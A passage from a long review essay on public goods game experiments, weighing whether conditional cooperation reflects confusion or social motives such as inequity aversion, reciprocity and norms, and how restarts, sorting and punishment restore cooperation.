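| Unconditional contribution, out of 20 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Average belief about others | 8.3 | 10.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion is unlikely to explain the usual patterns of cooperation.

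The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial role for confusion. The paper's own power calculations show that it had a good chance of detecting an effect on the unconditional contribution only if the contribution fell by at least about 3.8 tokens, from 9.2 to 5.4. Confusion could therefore account for a quarter or a third of contributions and easily go undetected. The extra paragraph also did not significantly change how well people answered the control questions, so some of them may not have taken it in.

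The informed group's choices are more persuasive than the comparison. Two thirds of the people told that contributing nothing always earns the most still filled in a conditionally cooperative schedule. Since each schedule applied to a single round, they couldn't have been trying to influence later contributions. It is hard to believe that nearly all of them misread the instructions, though some may have.

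Ralph-Christopher Bayer, Elke Renner and Rupert Sausgruber reached a similar conclusion in *Confusion and learning in the voluntary contributions game* (2013). They compared the standard game with one in which players had only limited information about it and had to learn from experience. They found that simple learning didn't produce the changes in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and concluded that cooperation and its decline are not purely a product of confusion and learning, though both may play a part.

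Asking people whether they understood is less useful. In the one-shot games that Struwe and colleagues ran, only 2.8 percent said they hadn't fully understood the task, and excluding them didn't change the results. People also didn't choose completely at random, since their contributions weren't spread evenly over the possible amounts. This is good evidence against one kind of confusion, but someone who confidently mistakes the game for a threshold game will say they understood it and won't choose at random.

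### The dispute over a compulsory quiz

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to remove confusion before measuring cooperation. In two experiments, they gave participants extra training, including a quiz they had to answer correctly to continue, and then compared play with humans to play with computers. The mix of player types differed significantly between the two, and people contributed significantly more when their partners were human. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, not confusion, are the crucial factor when people play with each other.

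Two groups of researchers published critiques within months. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, focused on how Wang and colleagues had measured understanding. In their new question, Wang and colleagues told participants that the other members had contributed 30 units in total and asked how much to contribute to maximise their own benefit. By this measure, only 2.5 percent of people in one experiment and 4 percent in the other misunderstood the game. But in the latter experiment, 74 percent incorrectly answered the 2016 question, which asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what others contribute.

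Wang and colleagues argued that the older question wasn't directly relevant to whether people misunderstand the game. Strømland and colleagues reply that anyone who understands the game should be able to answer both the older question and the newer one. A person can work out that giving zero is best when the others give 30 without realising that it is best whatever they give. Some people may also believe their choice can influence what others contribute in the same round, which the newer question wouldn't detect.

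In a single experiment, the share of people classed as confused is either 4 percent or 74 percent, depending on which question is used. Neither question is ideal: the newer one resembles the calculations people have just practised in the quiz, and the older one is easy to misread, because a player's *earnings* depend on what others contribute even though the best contribution doesn't. The true share could well be somewhere in between.

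Wang and colleagues also found no significant relationship between people's types and their answers to the older question. Strømland and colleagues point out that 72 participants are too few to detect one reliably. They cite a study of 2,042 people by Toke Fosgaard, Lars Gårn Hansen and Erik Wengström. About 40 percent of the participants answered a question similar to the newer one incorrectly, despite having passed a quiz, and the mix of types did differ between people who were confused and people who weren't.

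Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that Wang and colleagues credited their extra training for the low level of confusion without running a comparison group with less training, so we can't tell how much difference the training made. Fosgaard and Wengström also want researchers to test whether people know what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves, since people make mistakes about both. The amount of confusion they measured changed when they described the same game as taking from a shared pot instead of giving to it.

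Both critiques also point out that people still contributed when playing with computers after all this training. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main motive.

In *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues argue that confusion should not be used to explain cooperation in these experiments. In the first, they add that researchers should minimise confusion instead. That is a good aim for future experiments, but it leaves open how many participants were confused in the many experiments that relied on ordinary instructions, including those that produced the best-known figures for conditional cooperation.

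### What does giving to a computer mean?

People who contribute to a computer may be following habits from ordinary life rather than making a mistake, even though the contribution can't help anyone. Someone who is used to doing their share may do it without stopping to think that a computer has no use for the money. Burton-Chellew and colleagues cite a study in which people who said they had treated computers like humans gave more to computers.

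They don't think this is enough to defend the usual interpretation. A confused player who thinks the best choice depends on what the others do would also treat computers and humans alike. And if people give to computers out of habit, they may give to anonymous strangers in a one-shot game out of the same habit, so those contributions wouldn't be evidence of how much they care about the strangers either. This is a fair point, but a habit of doing one's share is still quite different from trying to make money and failing.

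Fosgaard and Wengström mention that Ferraro and Vossler's participants playing with computers contributed less when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. If participants were following a norm of generosity, the word "donation" should have made them contribute more. "Investment" suggests a profit, so the result fits better with participants trying to make money.

*Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) suggests the opposite. In its experiment, people played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner. Cooperating took one unit from the player and gave the partner three, while defecting gave the player one unit and took one from the partner. In some treatments, every partner was a program that always cooperated, but only some participants knew they were facing bots.

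| Partners | How often participants cooperated |
| --- | --- |
| Other participants | 14.3% |
| Always cooperate, and participants don't know this | 31.3% |
| Always cooperate, and participants know this | 32.8% |
| Always cooperate, and participants know they are bots | 17.3% |

People cooperated about half as often when they knew that nobody would benefit. The same 122 people played in the first three treatments. A different group of 120 played with known bots, and they scored lower on a test of concern for others taken after the game, which could explain part of the gap. But among people the test classed as prosocial, cooperation was still only 28 percent with known bots, compared with 48 percent in the third treatment.

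The result is also hard to explain with payoff-based learning. Against a partner who always cooperates, a player always earns four units by defecting and two by cooperating, so the advantage of defecting should be very easy to learn. Yet cooperation held steady or rose slightly over the 15 rounds, while it fell when people played with each other.

Conditional cooperation doesn't fit the results perfectly either. People who knew that their partner would cooperate should have cooperated more from the first round, but Shen and colleagues found no significant difference at the start. People also defected two thirds of the time even when their partner was certain to cooperate. Shen and colleagues conclude that people have a prosocial bias but often take the chance to earn more.

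### Results that each account struggles to explain

Confusion doesn't easily explain the behavior of people who know what pays most and contribute anyway, such as the Munich students who had read the answer. It also doesn't easily explain why the Zurich students' schedules looked so similar before and after ten rounds of play. If those rounds had taught them that contributing loses money, many more should have entered zero in every row afterwards. The restart effect, a jump in contributions when a finished game starts again, is also hard to explain by confusion, since people shouldn't forget within minutes what they have just learned.

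Defenders can answer that learning is slow and often incomplete, especially when other players' contributions hide the cost of one's own. That would also explain why, as Andreozzi and colleagues observe, cooperation rarely disappears altogether. But slower and less complete learning can explain less of the decline in cooperation.

Conditional cooperation doesn't explain why showing people earnings they could have calculated speeds up the decline in contributions, or why they give less to computers after playing with humans. It also can't explain why people hold back when contributing everything would be best for everyone, including themselves. Many people may still be willing to cooperate, but if these findings hold, a schedule that rises with others' contributions isn't enough to identify them.

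Both accounts can be partly true, even of the same person. A player may want to contribute a fair share, underestimate what it costs, and give less once the cost becomes clear. Such a player would learn from earnings and also respond to what others do. Most of these experiments compare averages between groups, which can't show how many people are like this.

More recent work on individual players hasn't resolved whether conditional cooperators are confused. Hausladen and colleagues describe decisions in repeated games as switches between cooperative and defecting intentions, which fits players who alternate between the two over many rounds. But a selfish player who reverses course whenever earnings fall could produce a similar record, because earnings rise and fall with the others' contributions.

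## What motives would lead someone to match others' contributions?

Some conditional cooperators understand that contributing costs them money and still contribute more when others do. They may do so because they care about other people, but the simplest kinds of caring wouldn't lead someone to match others' contributions.

### Altruism and the pleasure of giving

Suppose an altruist values each point that another player earns at w points of her own. In the standard game, contributing a token costs her 0.6 points and gives the other three players 0.4 points each, or 1.2 in total. Contributing is worthwhile if 1.2 × w is more than 0.6, so she contributes all 20 tokens if w is above one half and nothing if it is below. The others' contributions don't affect her decision, because each token costs her the same and helps them by the same amount whatever they do.

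Other people may enjoy giving, which economists call "warm glow". If the first few tokens please a player more than later ones, she will stop when the next token brings her less than 0.6 points' worth of pleasure. That stopping point doesn't depend on what others give either. Katuščák and Miklánek (2018) point out in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Goods Games?* that both theories predict a person will contribute the same amount however much others contribute.

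If people give more when they are richer, warm glow could make a player contribute slightly more when others do, since their contributions raise the player's earnings. But this effect would make someone match the others token for token only by an unlikely coincidence. To explain matching, we need a motive that depends on how a player's contribution or earnings compare with other people's, or on what other people's contributions reveal about them.

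### Disliking unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more. They call this inequity aversion. In a group of four, player i's satisfaction is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − (α/3) × (total amount by which others are ahead of i) − (β/3) × (total amount by which i is ahead of others).

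Here πᵢ is the player's own earnings, α is how much she dislikes being behind, and β is how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least β. They also assume that β is at least 0, and that it is below 1 because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their advantage.

All four players get the same amount from the pot, so the gap between two players' earnings equals the gap between their contributions. Suppose the other three contribute 10 tokens each. If a player contributes 9 instead of 10, she gains 0.6 points but ends up one point ahead of each of the others, which lowers her utility by β. She therefore matches them if β is greater than 0.6, which is 1 minus the marginal return. If β is less than 0.6, she gains from holding back every token and contributes nothing. She never contributes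 more than the others, because that would reduce her earnings and put her behind.

Now suppose that two of the others contribute 10 each and she knows that the last one will contribute nothing. Contributing 9 instead of 10 still gains her 0.6 points. It puts her one point ahead of the two contributors, which costs her 2β/3, but it also leaves her one point less behind the free rider, which is worth α/3. So she contributes 10 only if

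2β/3 − α/3 > 0.6, or equivalently 2β − α > 1.8.

Nobody can meet this condition under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, because α is at least β and β is below 1, so 2β − α is also below 1. The other two contributors face the same calculation, so one player who is certain to free ride ends all cooperation in a group of four, even if the other three care a great deal about equality.

Players usually aren't certain what others will contribute. A player with an α of 1 and a β of 0.8 might think that either all three others will contribute 10 tokens or exactly one of them will free ride. Each token she contributes, up to 10, brings her a net gain of 0.2 points if nobody free rides and a net loss of 0.4 points if somebody does. She should therefore contribute only if she thinks the chance that nobody free rides is above two thirds. With the same preferences, she contributes 10 tokens if she puts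 that chance at 70 percent and nothing if she puts it at 60 percent.

Even a group in which everyone has a β above 0.6 can get stuck at zero contributions. If each player expects the others to contribute nothing, each contributes nothing, and their expectations are confirmed. The same is true of any other amount that all players expect each other to contribute.

Fehr and Schmidt used results from bargaining experiments to guess how β varies between people, and put 40 percent of the population at 0.6 and everyone else at 0.25 or below. With a marginal return of 0.5, players need a β above 0.5 to contribute. Only about 2.6 percent (0.4⁴) of randomly formed groups of four would consist entirely of such people, so almost every group should end up contributing nothing. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73 percent of 1,042 participants contributed nothing in the final round. The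 model broadly predicts this, but it doesn't explain the other quarter of participants, and Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that it can't explain how play changes over time.

A higher marginal return makes cooperation less fragile. At 0.75, a player needs a β of only 0.25 to match three equal contributors. If one of the other three is certain to free ride, the condition becomes 2β − α > 0.75, which a player with α and β both equal to 0.8 would meet. This may partly explain why contributions barely fell at that return in the 1984 experiment by Isaac, Walker and Thomas.

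The model doesn't account well for people who match only partly. It predicts that a player facing three equal contributors will either match them exactly or contribute nothing, but many conditional cooperators contribute about half as much as the others. For a different game, Fehr and Schmidt suggest that each additional point ahead may bother people more than the last. That wouldn't produce half-matching here. Such a player would contribute less than the others, up to the gap at which getting another point ahead bothered her as much as losing 0.6 points. She would contribute nothing while the others' contributions were smaller than that gap, and then one more token for each additional token they each contributed.

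An inequity-averse player's contribution also depends on how the others' contributions are distributed, which contribution schedules don't record. If the three other players contribute 10 each, a player with a β of 0.8 contributes 10. If they contribute 15, 15 and 0, she contributes nothing, although the average is still 10.

### Reciprocity, conformity and norms

A reciprocator responds to how other people treat her. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. In a public goods game, a reciprocator sees a large contribution from others as kind and contributes in return. If others contribute little, she thinks they have treated her badly and holds back.

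Intentions matter to a reciprocator but not to someone who only dislikes unequal earnings. Fehr and Schmidt describe Sally Blount's test of this difference, a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Some people rejected unequal splits even when a random device had proposed them, which suggests that they disliked the inequality itself. But people demanded a larger share when the other player had chosen the split, so intentions mattered too.

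Conformity means doing what others do, regardless of how it affects anyone's earnings. A conformist may treat other people's contributions as a standard to live up to, or she may be unsure what to do and assume that others know better. In the second case, conformity is hard to distinguish from confusion.

People who follow social norms may care about what others approve of as well as what others do. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* distinguished between these motives among 276 people. It found that 11.6 percent cooperated mainly because they thought others would, 14.1 percent mainly because they thought others believed they should, and 10.9 percent for both reasons about equally.

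A follow-up, *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, varied what participants heard about their group. They contributed 31 points on average when they heard that most members neither contributed at least 50 points nor thought people should, and 42 when they heard that most members contributed that much but didn't think people should. When they heard that most members thought people should, they contributed 49, whether or not most members did so themselves. A contribution schedule measures only how people respond to others' contributions, so it would miss this effect of approval. But both experiments involved a risk to the whole group, so self-interest may explain some of the contributions.

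In *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), between 55 and 70 percent of participants obeyed an arbitrary rule even though doing so cost them money. Desmet and Engel (2021) found in *People are conditional rule followers* that people follow such a rule more when others do. But learning that few others followed the rule didn't make people follow it less, whereas conditional cooperators contribute less when others contribute little. A general tendency to follow rules therefore can't fully explain conditional cooperation.

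### What happens when a machine chooses?

These motives should lead to different behavior when a computer sets the other players' contributions at random and real people still receive the earnings. A reciprocator has no kindness to return, so she should ignore the computer's numbers. A conformist should ignore them too, since they aren't evidence of how people behave. Someone who follows a norm may still contribute, but the amount should depend on what she thinks people do or approve of, not on the computer's numbers. An inequity-averse player should keep matching, because she would still earn more than the others if she contributed less than the computer did for them.

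Katuščák and Miklánek used these differences to separate the motives. In their experiment, 191 students in Prague played in groups of four, with 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.75. Each student filled in four contribution schedules, in varying order. The schedules differed only in where the numbers in the table came from, and each version removed one more reason to match.

| What the student responds to | Motives that could still cause matching | Slope of the average schedule | Conditional cooperators |
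| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions the other members chose | Reciprocity, conformity, inequity aversion, residual factors | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Contributions copied from three people outside the group | Conformity, inequity aversion, residual factors | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Contributions a computer drew at random | Inequity aversion, residual factors | 0.440 | 52.9% |
| Random numbers unrelated to the others' contributions | Residual factors | 0.322 | 40.8% |

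The residual factors are mainly confusion and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence one's answer). In the last version, the computer drew the others' contributions independently of the table, so the student could learn nothing from the numbers in it. The schedules still rose by about a third of a token for each extra token in the table.

Katuščák and Miklánek attribute each fall in the slope to the motive they had just removed. Inequity aversion accounts for 24 percent of the original slope, conformity for 10.5 percent and reciprocity for 0.5 percent. Residual factors account for the remaining 65 percent. The conformity estimate is only weakly significant. The reciprocity estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so reciprocity could account for up to a tenth of the slope.

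Among students who saw the meaningless numbers first, 48 percent were still conditional cooperators, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise only because students carried over earlier answers without noticing the difference. The researchers later repeated the first and last versions with clearer instructions and 60 new people in each. The slope for meaningless numbers was 59 percent as steep as the usual one, and 45 percent as steep among people who had answered every quiz question correctly.

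These percentages are correct only if the effects of the motives add up, which may not be true. Suppose either reciprocity or a dislike of inequality would be enough to make a student match. When the experimenters remove reciprocity, she still matches because she dislikes inequality, so reciprocity appears to have no effect. The near-zero estimate shows that reciprocity adds little when the other motives are present, but not that few people would reciprocate. The high marginal return also makes inequity-averse people more willing to match than they would be in the standard game.

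An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In *Conformism and reciprocity in public good provision* (Bardsley and Sausgruber, 2005), people saw contributions by their own group and by another group whose contributions didn't affect them. Any response to the other group counted as conformity. Katuščák and Miklánek report that conformity accounted for a third of the effect and reciprocity for two thirds, but they argue that the method understates conformity.

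The two results are closer than they look, because Bardsley and Sausgruber didn't separate reciprocity from inequity aversion, and the two thirds they attribute to reciprocity may include both. Leaving out the residual factors in the Prague experiment, conformity accounts for 30 percent, and inequity aversion and reciprocity together account for 70 percent. The main disagreement is over what to call the larger share, and the Prague results suggest that it is mostly inequity aversion.

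Replacing one member of a group with a machine may make little difference to how much the others contribute. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, analysed 236 people who played ten rounds in groups of three humans and one computer program. They told some groups that the program was an AI and others that it was human. Players responded to what their group had contributed in the previous round, and any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than 5 of their 100 tokens.

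This is only weak evidence against reciprocity, because players saw the group's total and couldn't tell who had contributed what. Even players who were told about the AI had two human partners whose kindness they could return. Mutzner and colleagues note that earlier studies of two-player games, where people know whose choice they are responding to, consistently found less cooperation with machines than with people.

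### Matching only when it helps

In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi and colleagues changed the payoffs instead of the source of the contributions. They had 148 people in England fill in schedules for four games, with each token labelled with its value. In the standard linear game, a token was worth £1 to a player who kept it and 40p to every group member if she contributed it.

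In another game, the value of keeping a token varied. Each of the first seven tokens a player contributed would have been worth less if kept than the 40p the player got back from contributing it, so a selfish player should contribute exactly 7, whatever the others do. Contributing fewer than 7 leaves everyone worse off, including the player. If the others contribute only 2 or 3 tokens, someone who matches out of habit or confusion should still copy them, but someone who understands the payoffs should not.

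| Others' average | Selfish player | Player who always matches | Typical strong matcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 12 | about 12 |
| 20 | 7 | 20 | about 20 |

The last column describes the strong matchers, the 27 percent of the sample who had matched others almost exactly in the linear game. They matched when this raised the group's earnings, and otherwise typically chose the amount that earned them the most. They did much the same in a game where that selfish amount falls from 9 tokens to 2 as others contribute more. The typical strong matcher in that game contributed less at first as the others' average rose, then began to match once the average passed 7. Only four of the 148 participants regularly made choices that hurt everyone in all three of the new games, and two of them were strong matchers.

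The people who looked confused, about 15 percent of the sample, contributed around 10 tokens in every game, whatever the others gave. They took an average of 201 seconds to answer the control questions, compared with 115 seconds for strong matchers and 113 for people who maximised their own earnings.

Inequity aversion doesn't explain the strong matchers' choices well. Suppose the others contribute 2 tokens each in the game where 7 is the selfish choice. A player's seventh token is worth 37p if she keeps it, so contributing it earns her 3p but puts her another 37p behind each of the others. With an α of 1, she would stop at 4 tokens, yet the typical strong matcher contributed 7. An inequity-averse player would do that only if she minded being ahead but hardly minded being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume.

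The same choice is hard to explain by reciprocity. A player could have punished stingy partners by keeping her seventh token, which would have cost her only 3p and each of them 40p. Strong matchers typically didn't do this, although they may have seen low contributions in this game as foolish rather than unkind.

Fallucchi and colleagues think compliance with a social norm fits best. In their formula, a player who contributes less than the others' average loses utility equal to ρ times the square of the shortfall, while one who contributes more has no such loss. In the linear game, the first token of shortfall saves a player 60p and lowers their utility by ρ, so anyone whose ρ is above about 0.6 matches exactly. But the formula assumes that the others' average is the norm, so it describes strong matching better than it explains it.

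It also fits weak matchers less well. Fallucchi and colleagues estimate a ρ between 0.015 and 0.03 for them. At 0.03, a player in the linear game would contribute nothing until the others averaged more than 10 tokens, and would then contribute 10 tokens less than that average. Inequity aversion has the same difficulty with half-matching.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Prague finding that residual factors cause most matching. If the strong matchers in England had slopes of about 1 and the weak matchers, 22 percent of the sample, had slopes of about one half, the strong matchers accounted for roughly 70 percent of the average slope. Most strong matchers seem to have understood the payoffs. The two experiments may have tested different kinds of understanding. A student in Prague could know exactly what a token was worth and still overlook that the numbers in the table had nothing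 to do with the other players. The labelled tokens in England may also have prevented confusion that the usual instructions allow.

### What the motive changes about a refusal

A player might contribute nothing because she has learned that one member of her group never contributes. If she is inequity-averse, she does so to avoid earning less than he does. She might contribute 20 tokens in a group without him, but in this group she would still contribute nothing if a computer had set his contribution to zero. If she is a reciprocator, she is responding to how he has treated her, so she might contribute if she learned that a computer had made the choice for him.

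A conformist may bear a free rider no ill will and simply think that contributing nothing is normal in their group. Learning that people in other groups contribute a lot could change her mind, even though it wouldn't change anyone's earnings in her own group. Someone who cares about others' approval might contribute just because she hears that her partners think everyone should.

None of this would change the contribution of an altruist who values another player's point at less than half of her own. But she would contribute everything, whatever the free rider did, if contributing cost her little enough or helped the others enough.

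## What restores cooperation after it has declined?

Players who have stopped contributing sometimes start again, and the reason they restart is evidence of why they stopped. A player who stopped because she learned that keeping every token earns the most has no reason to resume, since the payoffs haven't changed. But a conditional cooperator who stopped because she expected others to contribute little may resume as soon as she expects them to contribute more.

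Cooperation can recover without goodwill. A selfish player in a fixed group may contribute again to encourage the others, if enough rounds remain to profit from their response. To interpret a recovery, we therefore need to know whether the intervention changed what players expect from each other, what they earn by contributing, or both.

### Starting the game again

The simplest intervention is to announce more rounds, which is how researchers produce the restart effect. Andreoni did this in the second run of his experiment, with 15 Partners in fixed groups and 20 Strangers in changing ones. After the tenth round, he unexpectedly told the participants they had finished early and had time for another ten rounds under the same rules. He stopped after three because his budget didn't cover all ten.

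The Partners' average contribution, from an endowment of 50 tokens, returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round-one level. Six of the 15 contributed exactly what they had in round one, five gave more and four gave less. Their contributions in the next two rounds were also close to those in rounds two and three. The Strangers' average rose from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens but fell to 5.3 two rounds later, lower than before the announcement.

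Andreoni argued that if contributions had fallen because players had learned to free ride, a restart shouldn't have affected either condition. He concluded that most players had probably understood the incentives from the start. But he had only three groups of Partners, and he acknowledged that players may have learned that contributing nothing pays best in a single round without working out that the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Such a player would contribute nothing in round ten, when there was no later round to influence, and contribute again in round eleven, when there seemed to be nine more.

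A restart therefore changes incentives as well as expectations for players in fixed groups. The payoffs within a round stay the same, but a contribution can again influence what others in the group do later. A Stranger's contribution can't, which may be why Strangers' recovery was smaller and shorter. Andreoni suggested instead that fixed groups may use the restart to try to re-establish a norm at the highest level they had reached, while Strangers have little power to enforce one.

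Rachel Croson repeated the experiment in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), with groups of four and a restart that lasted the full ten rounds. The restart again had a much bigger effect on Partners. Croson concluded that her results were compatible with strategic play but not with simple learning. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* also reports a jump between rounds ten and eleven in three of its four treatments.

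Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. Andreoni cites an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker in which people repeatedly played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each game. Even after 25 games, cooperation still recovered at the start of each new one. By then people were unlikely to still be learning the payoffs, though they may well have learned that it pays to cooperate early and defect late.

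### Do expectations recover too?

If restarts work by making people more optimistic, their stated beliefs should rise along with their contributions. Chaudhuri (2018), in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, tested this with 188 students in Auckland. They played in groups of four with 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5, for 20 rounds, with restarts before rounds 11 and 16. Some students changed groups only at the restarts, so after a restart nobody had to continue with people who had disappointed them. The others changed groups every round. At four points in the game, about half of the students also guessed what their group would contribute.

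| Groups fixed between restarts | First restart | Second restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players not asked for their beliefs | 22% → 68% | 53% → 73% |
| Players asked for their beliefs | 25% → 39% | 20% → 31% |

The figures are average contributions, as a share of the endowment, in the rounds just before and just after each restart. Among students who changed groups every round, neither restart had a significant effect.

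Before round one, players in the fixed groups expected the others to contribute 51 percent. They expected 34 percent just before round ten and 43 percent immediately after a restart was announced. Contributions in round ten averaged only 25 percent, which gave players no reason to expect more, so the increase probably came from the restart and the prospect of new partners. Expectations before the first round of the second restart were about as high as after the first restart, even though contributions had declined again in between.

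Expectations recover, but probably not by enough to explain the whole jump in contributions. At the first restart, expectations rose by about 9 percentage points and contributions by about 13. If people change their contributions by roughly half of any change in what they expect others to contribute, as the instrumental-variable experiments suggest, higher expectations would account for only 4 or 5 of those 13 points. Some of the rest may come from players who had held back in round ten because it was the last round of that part of the game.

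Chaudhuri also divided players by how optimistic they had been before round one. Contributions rose most clearly among those who had started with middling or high expectations, which fits the idea that pessimism had been holding back people who were willing to cooperate. But the size of the increase did not differ significantly between optimists and pessimists. The tests also treat each player as independent, although the 64 people who stated beliefs in fixed groups formed only 16 groups at a time.

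The biggest recovery, from 22 to 68 percent, happened among players who weren't asked about their beliefs, so we can't know how much their expectations changed. Asking about beliefs may have made players think harder about the incentives, which is how Croson explained a similar earlier result.

### Self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the game

For many years, researchers treated the restart effect as one of the better arguments against the view that players merely learn to be selfish. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, used it to argue for self-interest. He reproduced the effect and then changed the game in two ways.

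In one version, players' contributions couldn't influence their groupmates, who couldn't see them, and the restart effect disappeared. This change shouldn't affect an altruist, because each token helps the other players just as much when they can't see where it came from. Burton-Chellew infers that people in the ordinary game start contributing again to get something back.

In another version, people knew that their groupmates were computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Contributions still rose at the restart, even though contributing couldn't benefit anyone or change what the computers did. Burton-Chellew attributes this to confusion about the payoffs. In an earlier version of the paper, he reports that he could also program the computers so that people's contributions increased towards the end of the game instead of declining.

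The version with hidden contributions is good evidence against unconditional altruism, but weaker evidence against conditional cooperation. A conditional cooperator starts contributing again if she expects others to. When contributions are hidden, she knows that the others have no strategic reason to start giving again, so her expectations may stay low. If they do, she will contribute little after the restart, as a selfish player would, and only a measure of players' expectations could tell the two types apart.

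The result with computers is harder to reconcile with a concern for others. Someone who starts contributing again when playing with a program isn't doing so because she has become more hopeful about people. She might be following a habit, as in the other experiments with computers, or she might think that a program modelled on human decisions will react to her as a human would. In that case she would be trying to influence it for her own benefit, and both of Burton-Chellew's results would reflect the same strategy, which can work on people but not on the program.

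Later research on confusion has mostly dealt with other evidence, such as the comparison of human and computer partners by Wang and colleagues.

An older experiment by Andreoni suggests that confusion and a wish to cooperate both matter. As Andreoni and Croson describe it, he paid some players according to how their earnings ranked against other people's, not by the earnings themselves. Contributing lowers a player's rank, and mutual cooperation can't raise everyone's, so only confusion remains as a reason to contribute. By this comparison, confusion accounted for at least a third of cooperation in the ordinary game and the wish to cooperate for at least 43 percent.

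The same data indicated that many players understood the selfish strategy well before they adopted it. They tried to get the others to cooperate and began to free ride only when that failed. For these players, a restart is a chance to try again. The jump in contributions after a restart doesn't show whether they want a good outcome for everyone or are trying to increase their own earnings.

### Putting cooperative people together

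A restart leaves free riders in the game. Some researchers have instead separated them from the other players, usually based on earlier contributions. If cooperation declines only because players learn that contributing costs them money, separating them shouldn't help, because a contributed token costs the same whoever else is in the group.

Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation*, grouped cooperative people together and told them that their groupmates were like-minded. These groups sustained almost efficient cooperation without any means of punishing one another. In a linear public goods game, this means that players contributed nearly everything they had.

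The cooperators who were grouped together also cooperated more than the most cooperative of the randomly formed groups. This is a demanding comparison, because some random groups will contain mostly cooperators by luck. Knowing that they are with other cooperators seems to make people cooperate more, beyond the effect of being with them. The sorting changed nobody's payoffs, so the obvious explanation is that people expected others to contribute, and each round of high contributions confirmed that expectation.

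Payoff-based learning does not easily explain this result. When the other members contribute steadily, a player who cuts her contribution sees her earnings rise at once. She should therefore learn that contributing is costly more easily in a stable, cooperative group than in an ordinary one, yet cooperation lasted. A defender of the learning account could answer that selecting high contributors also selects people who learn slowly or rarely try anything else.

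Gächter and Thöni found a high level of cooperation in groups of like-minded free riders, though they had expected none. The cooperation eventually collapsed, and they describe it as strategic. People who had looked unwilling to contribute were willing to do so while it might pay. High contributions in the early rounds of a fixed group are therefore a poor guide to who is a conditional cooperator, and the group's behavior as the end approaches is more informative.

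Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, compared a procedure that grouped players by their contributions without telling them with one that regrouped players at random. They used each player's first contribution to measure their disposition to cooperate, since it can't be a response to anything that has happened in the game. It was a useful predictor of later behaviour. Cooperative players became discouraged when they met people who didn't cooperate, and this lowered the average contribution.

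Because the players didn't know about the sorting, it could change their expectations only through what they saw their groups contribute. The sorting also gave them no new incentive to contribute. If they had known that high contributors would be placed together, even a selfish player might have contributed a lot to join a generous group. In a 2004 working paper with the same title, Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues show that grouping cooperative players together also improves their contributions in a model of self-interested players who keep track of reputations. Sustained cooperation therefore isn't enough to show that the players care about each other.

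Letting people choose their own groups doesn't seem to raise cooperation any more than having experimenters form the groups. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers on group formation in public goods games and similar dilemmas, and in a meta-analysis they found no difference in cooperation between the two methods. Cooperators were no more likely to end up with like-minded partners when they did the choosing, which would explain this result. They were very sensitive to the presence of free riders, whatever the sorting method.

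### Making free riding costly

Punishment reduces what a player earns by free riding. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players see what each member had contributed and then pay to reduce other members' earnings. Some players played ten rounds without punishment, and their contributions declined. They then played ten rounds with punishment, and contributions recovered, rising to near the maximum in groups that kept the same members.

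The payoffs in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* show why. Players in groups of four have 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.5. After each round they can buy punishment points for one token each, and every point received removes a tenth of a player's earnings. If three players contribute everything, the fourth earns 25 tokens by free riding and 20 by contributing everything. Two punishment points cut the free rider's earnings to 20, which removes the gain from free riding, and cost the punishers only two tokens in total.

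A selfish player who expects to receive more than two punishment points for free riding will contribute. Punishment also changes expectations, because a conditional cooperator can expect the threat to make potential free riders contribute. High contributions under punishment are therefore weak evidence that the contributors care about anyone else. The decision to punish is stronger evidence, because someone who pays to punish in the last round, or in a group that is about to break up, gets nothing back.

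*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* used 40-round games to compare punishment that costs money with public disapproval that doesn't. Contributions rose throughout with costly punishment, but with disapproval alone they rose for a while and then declined. A player learns from others' disapproval what they expect of her, but she loses no money by ignoring it.

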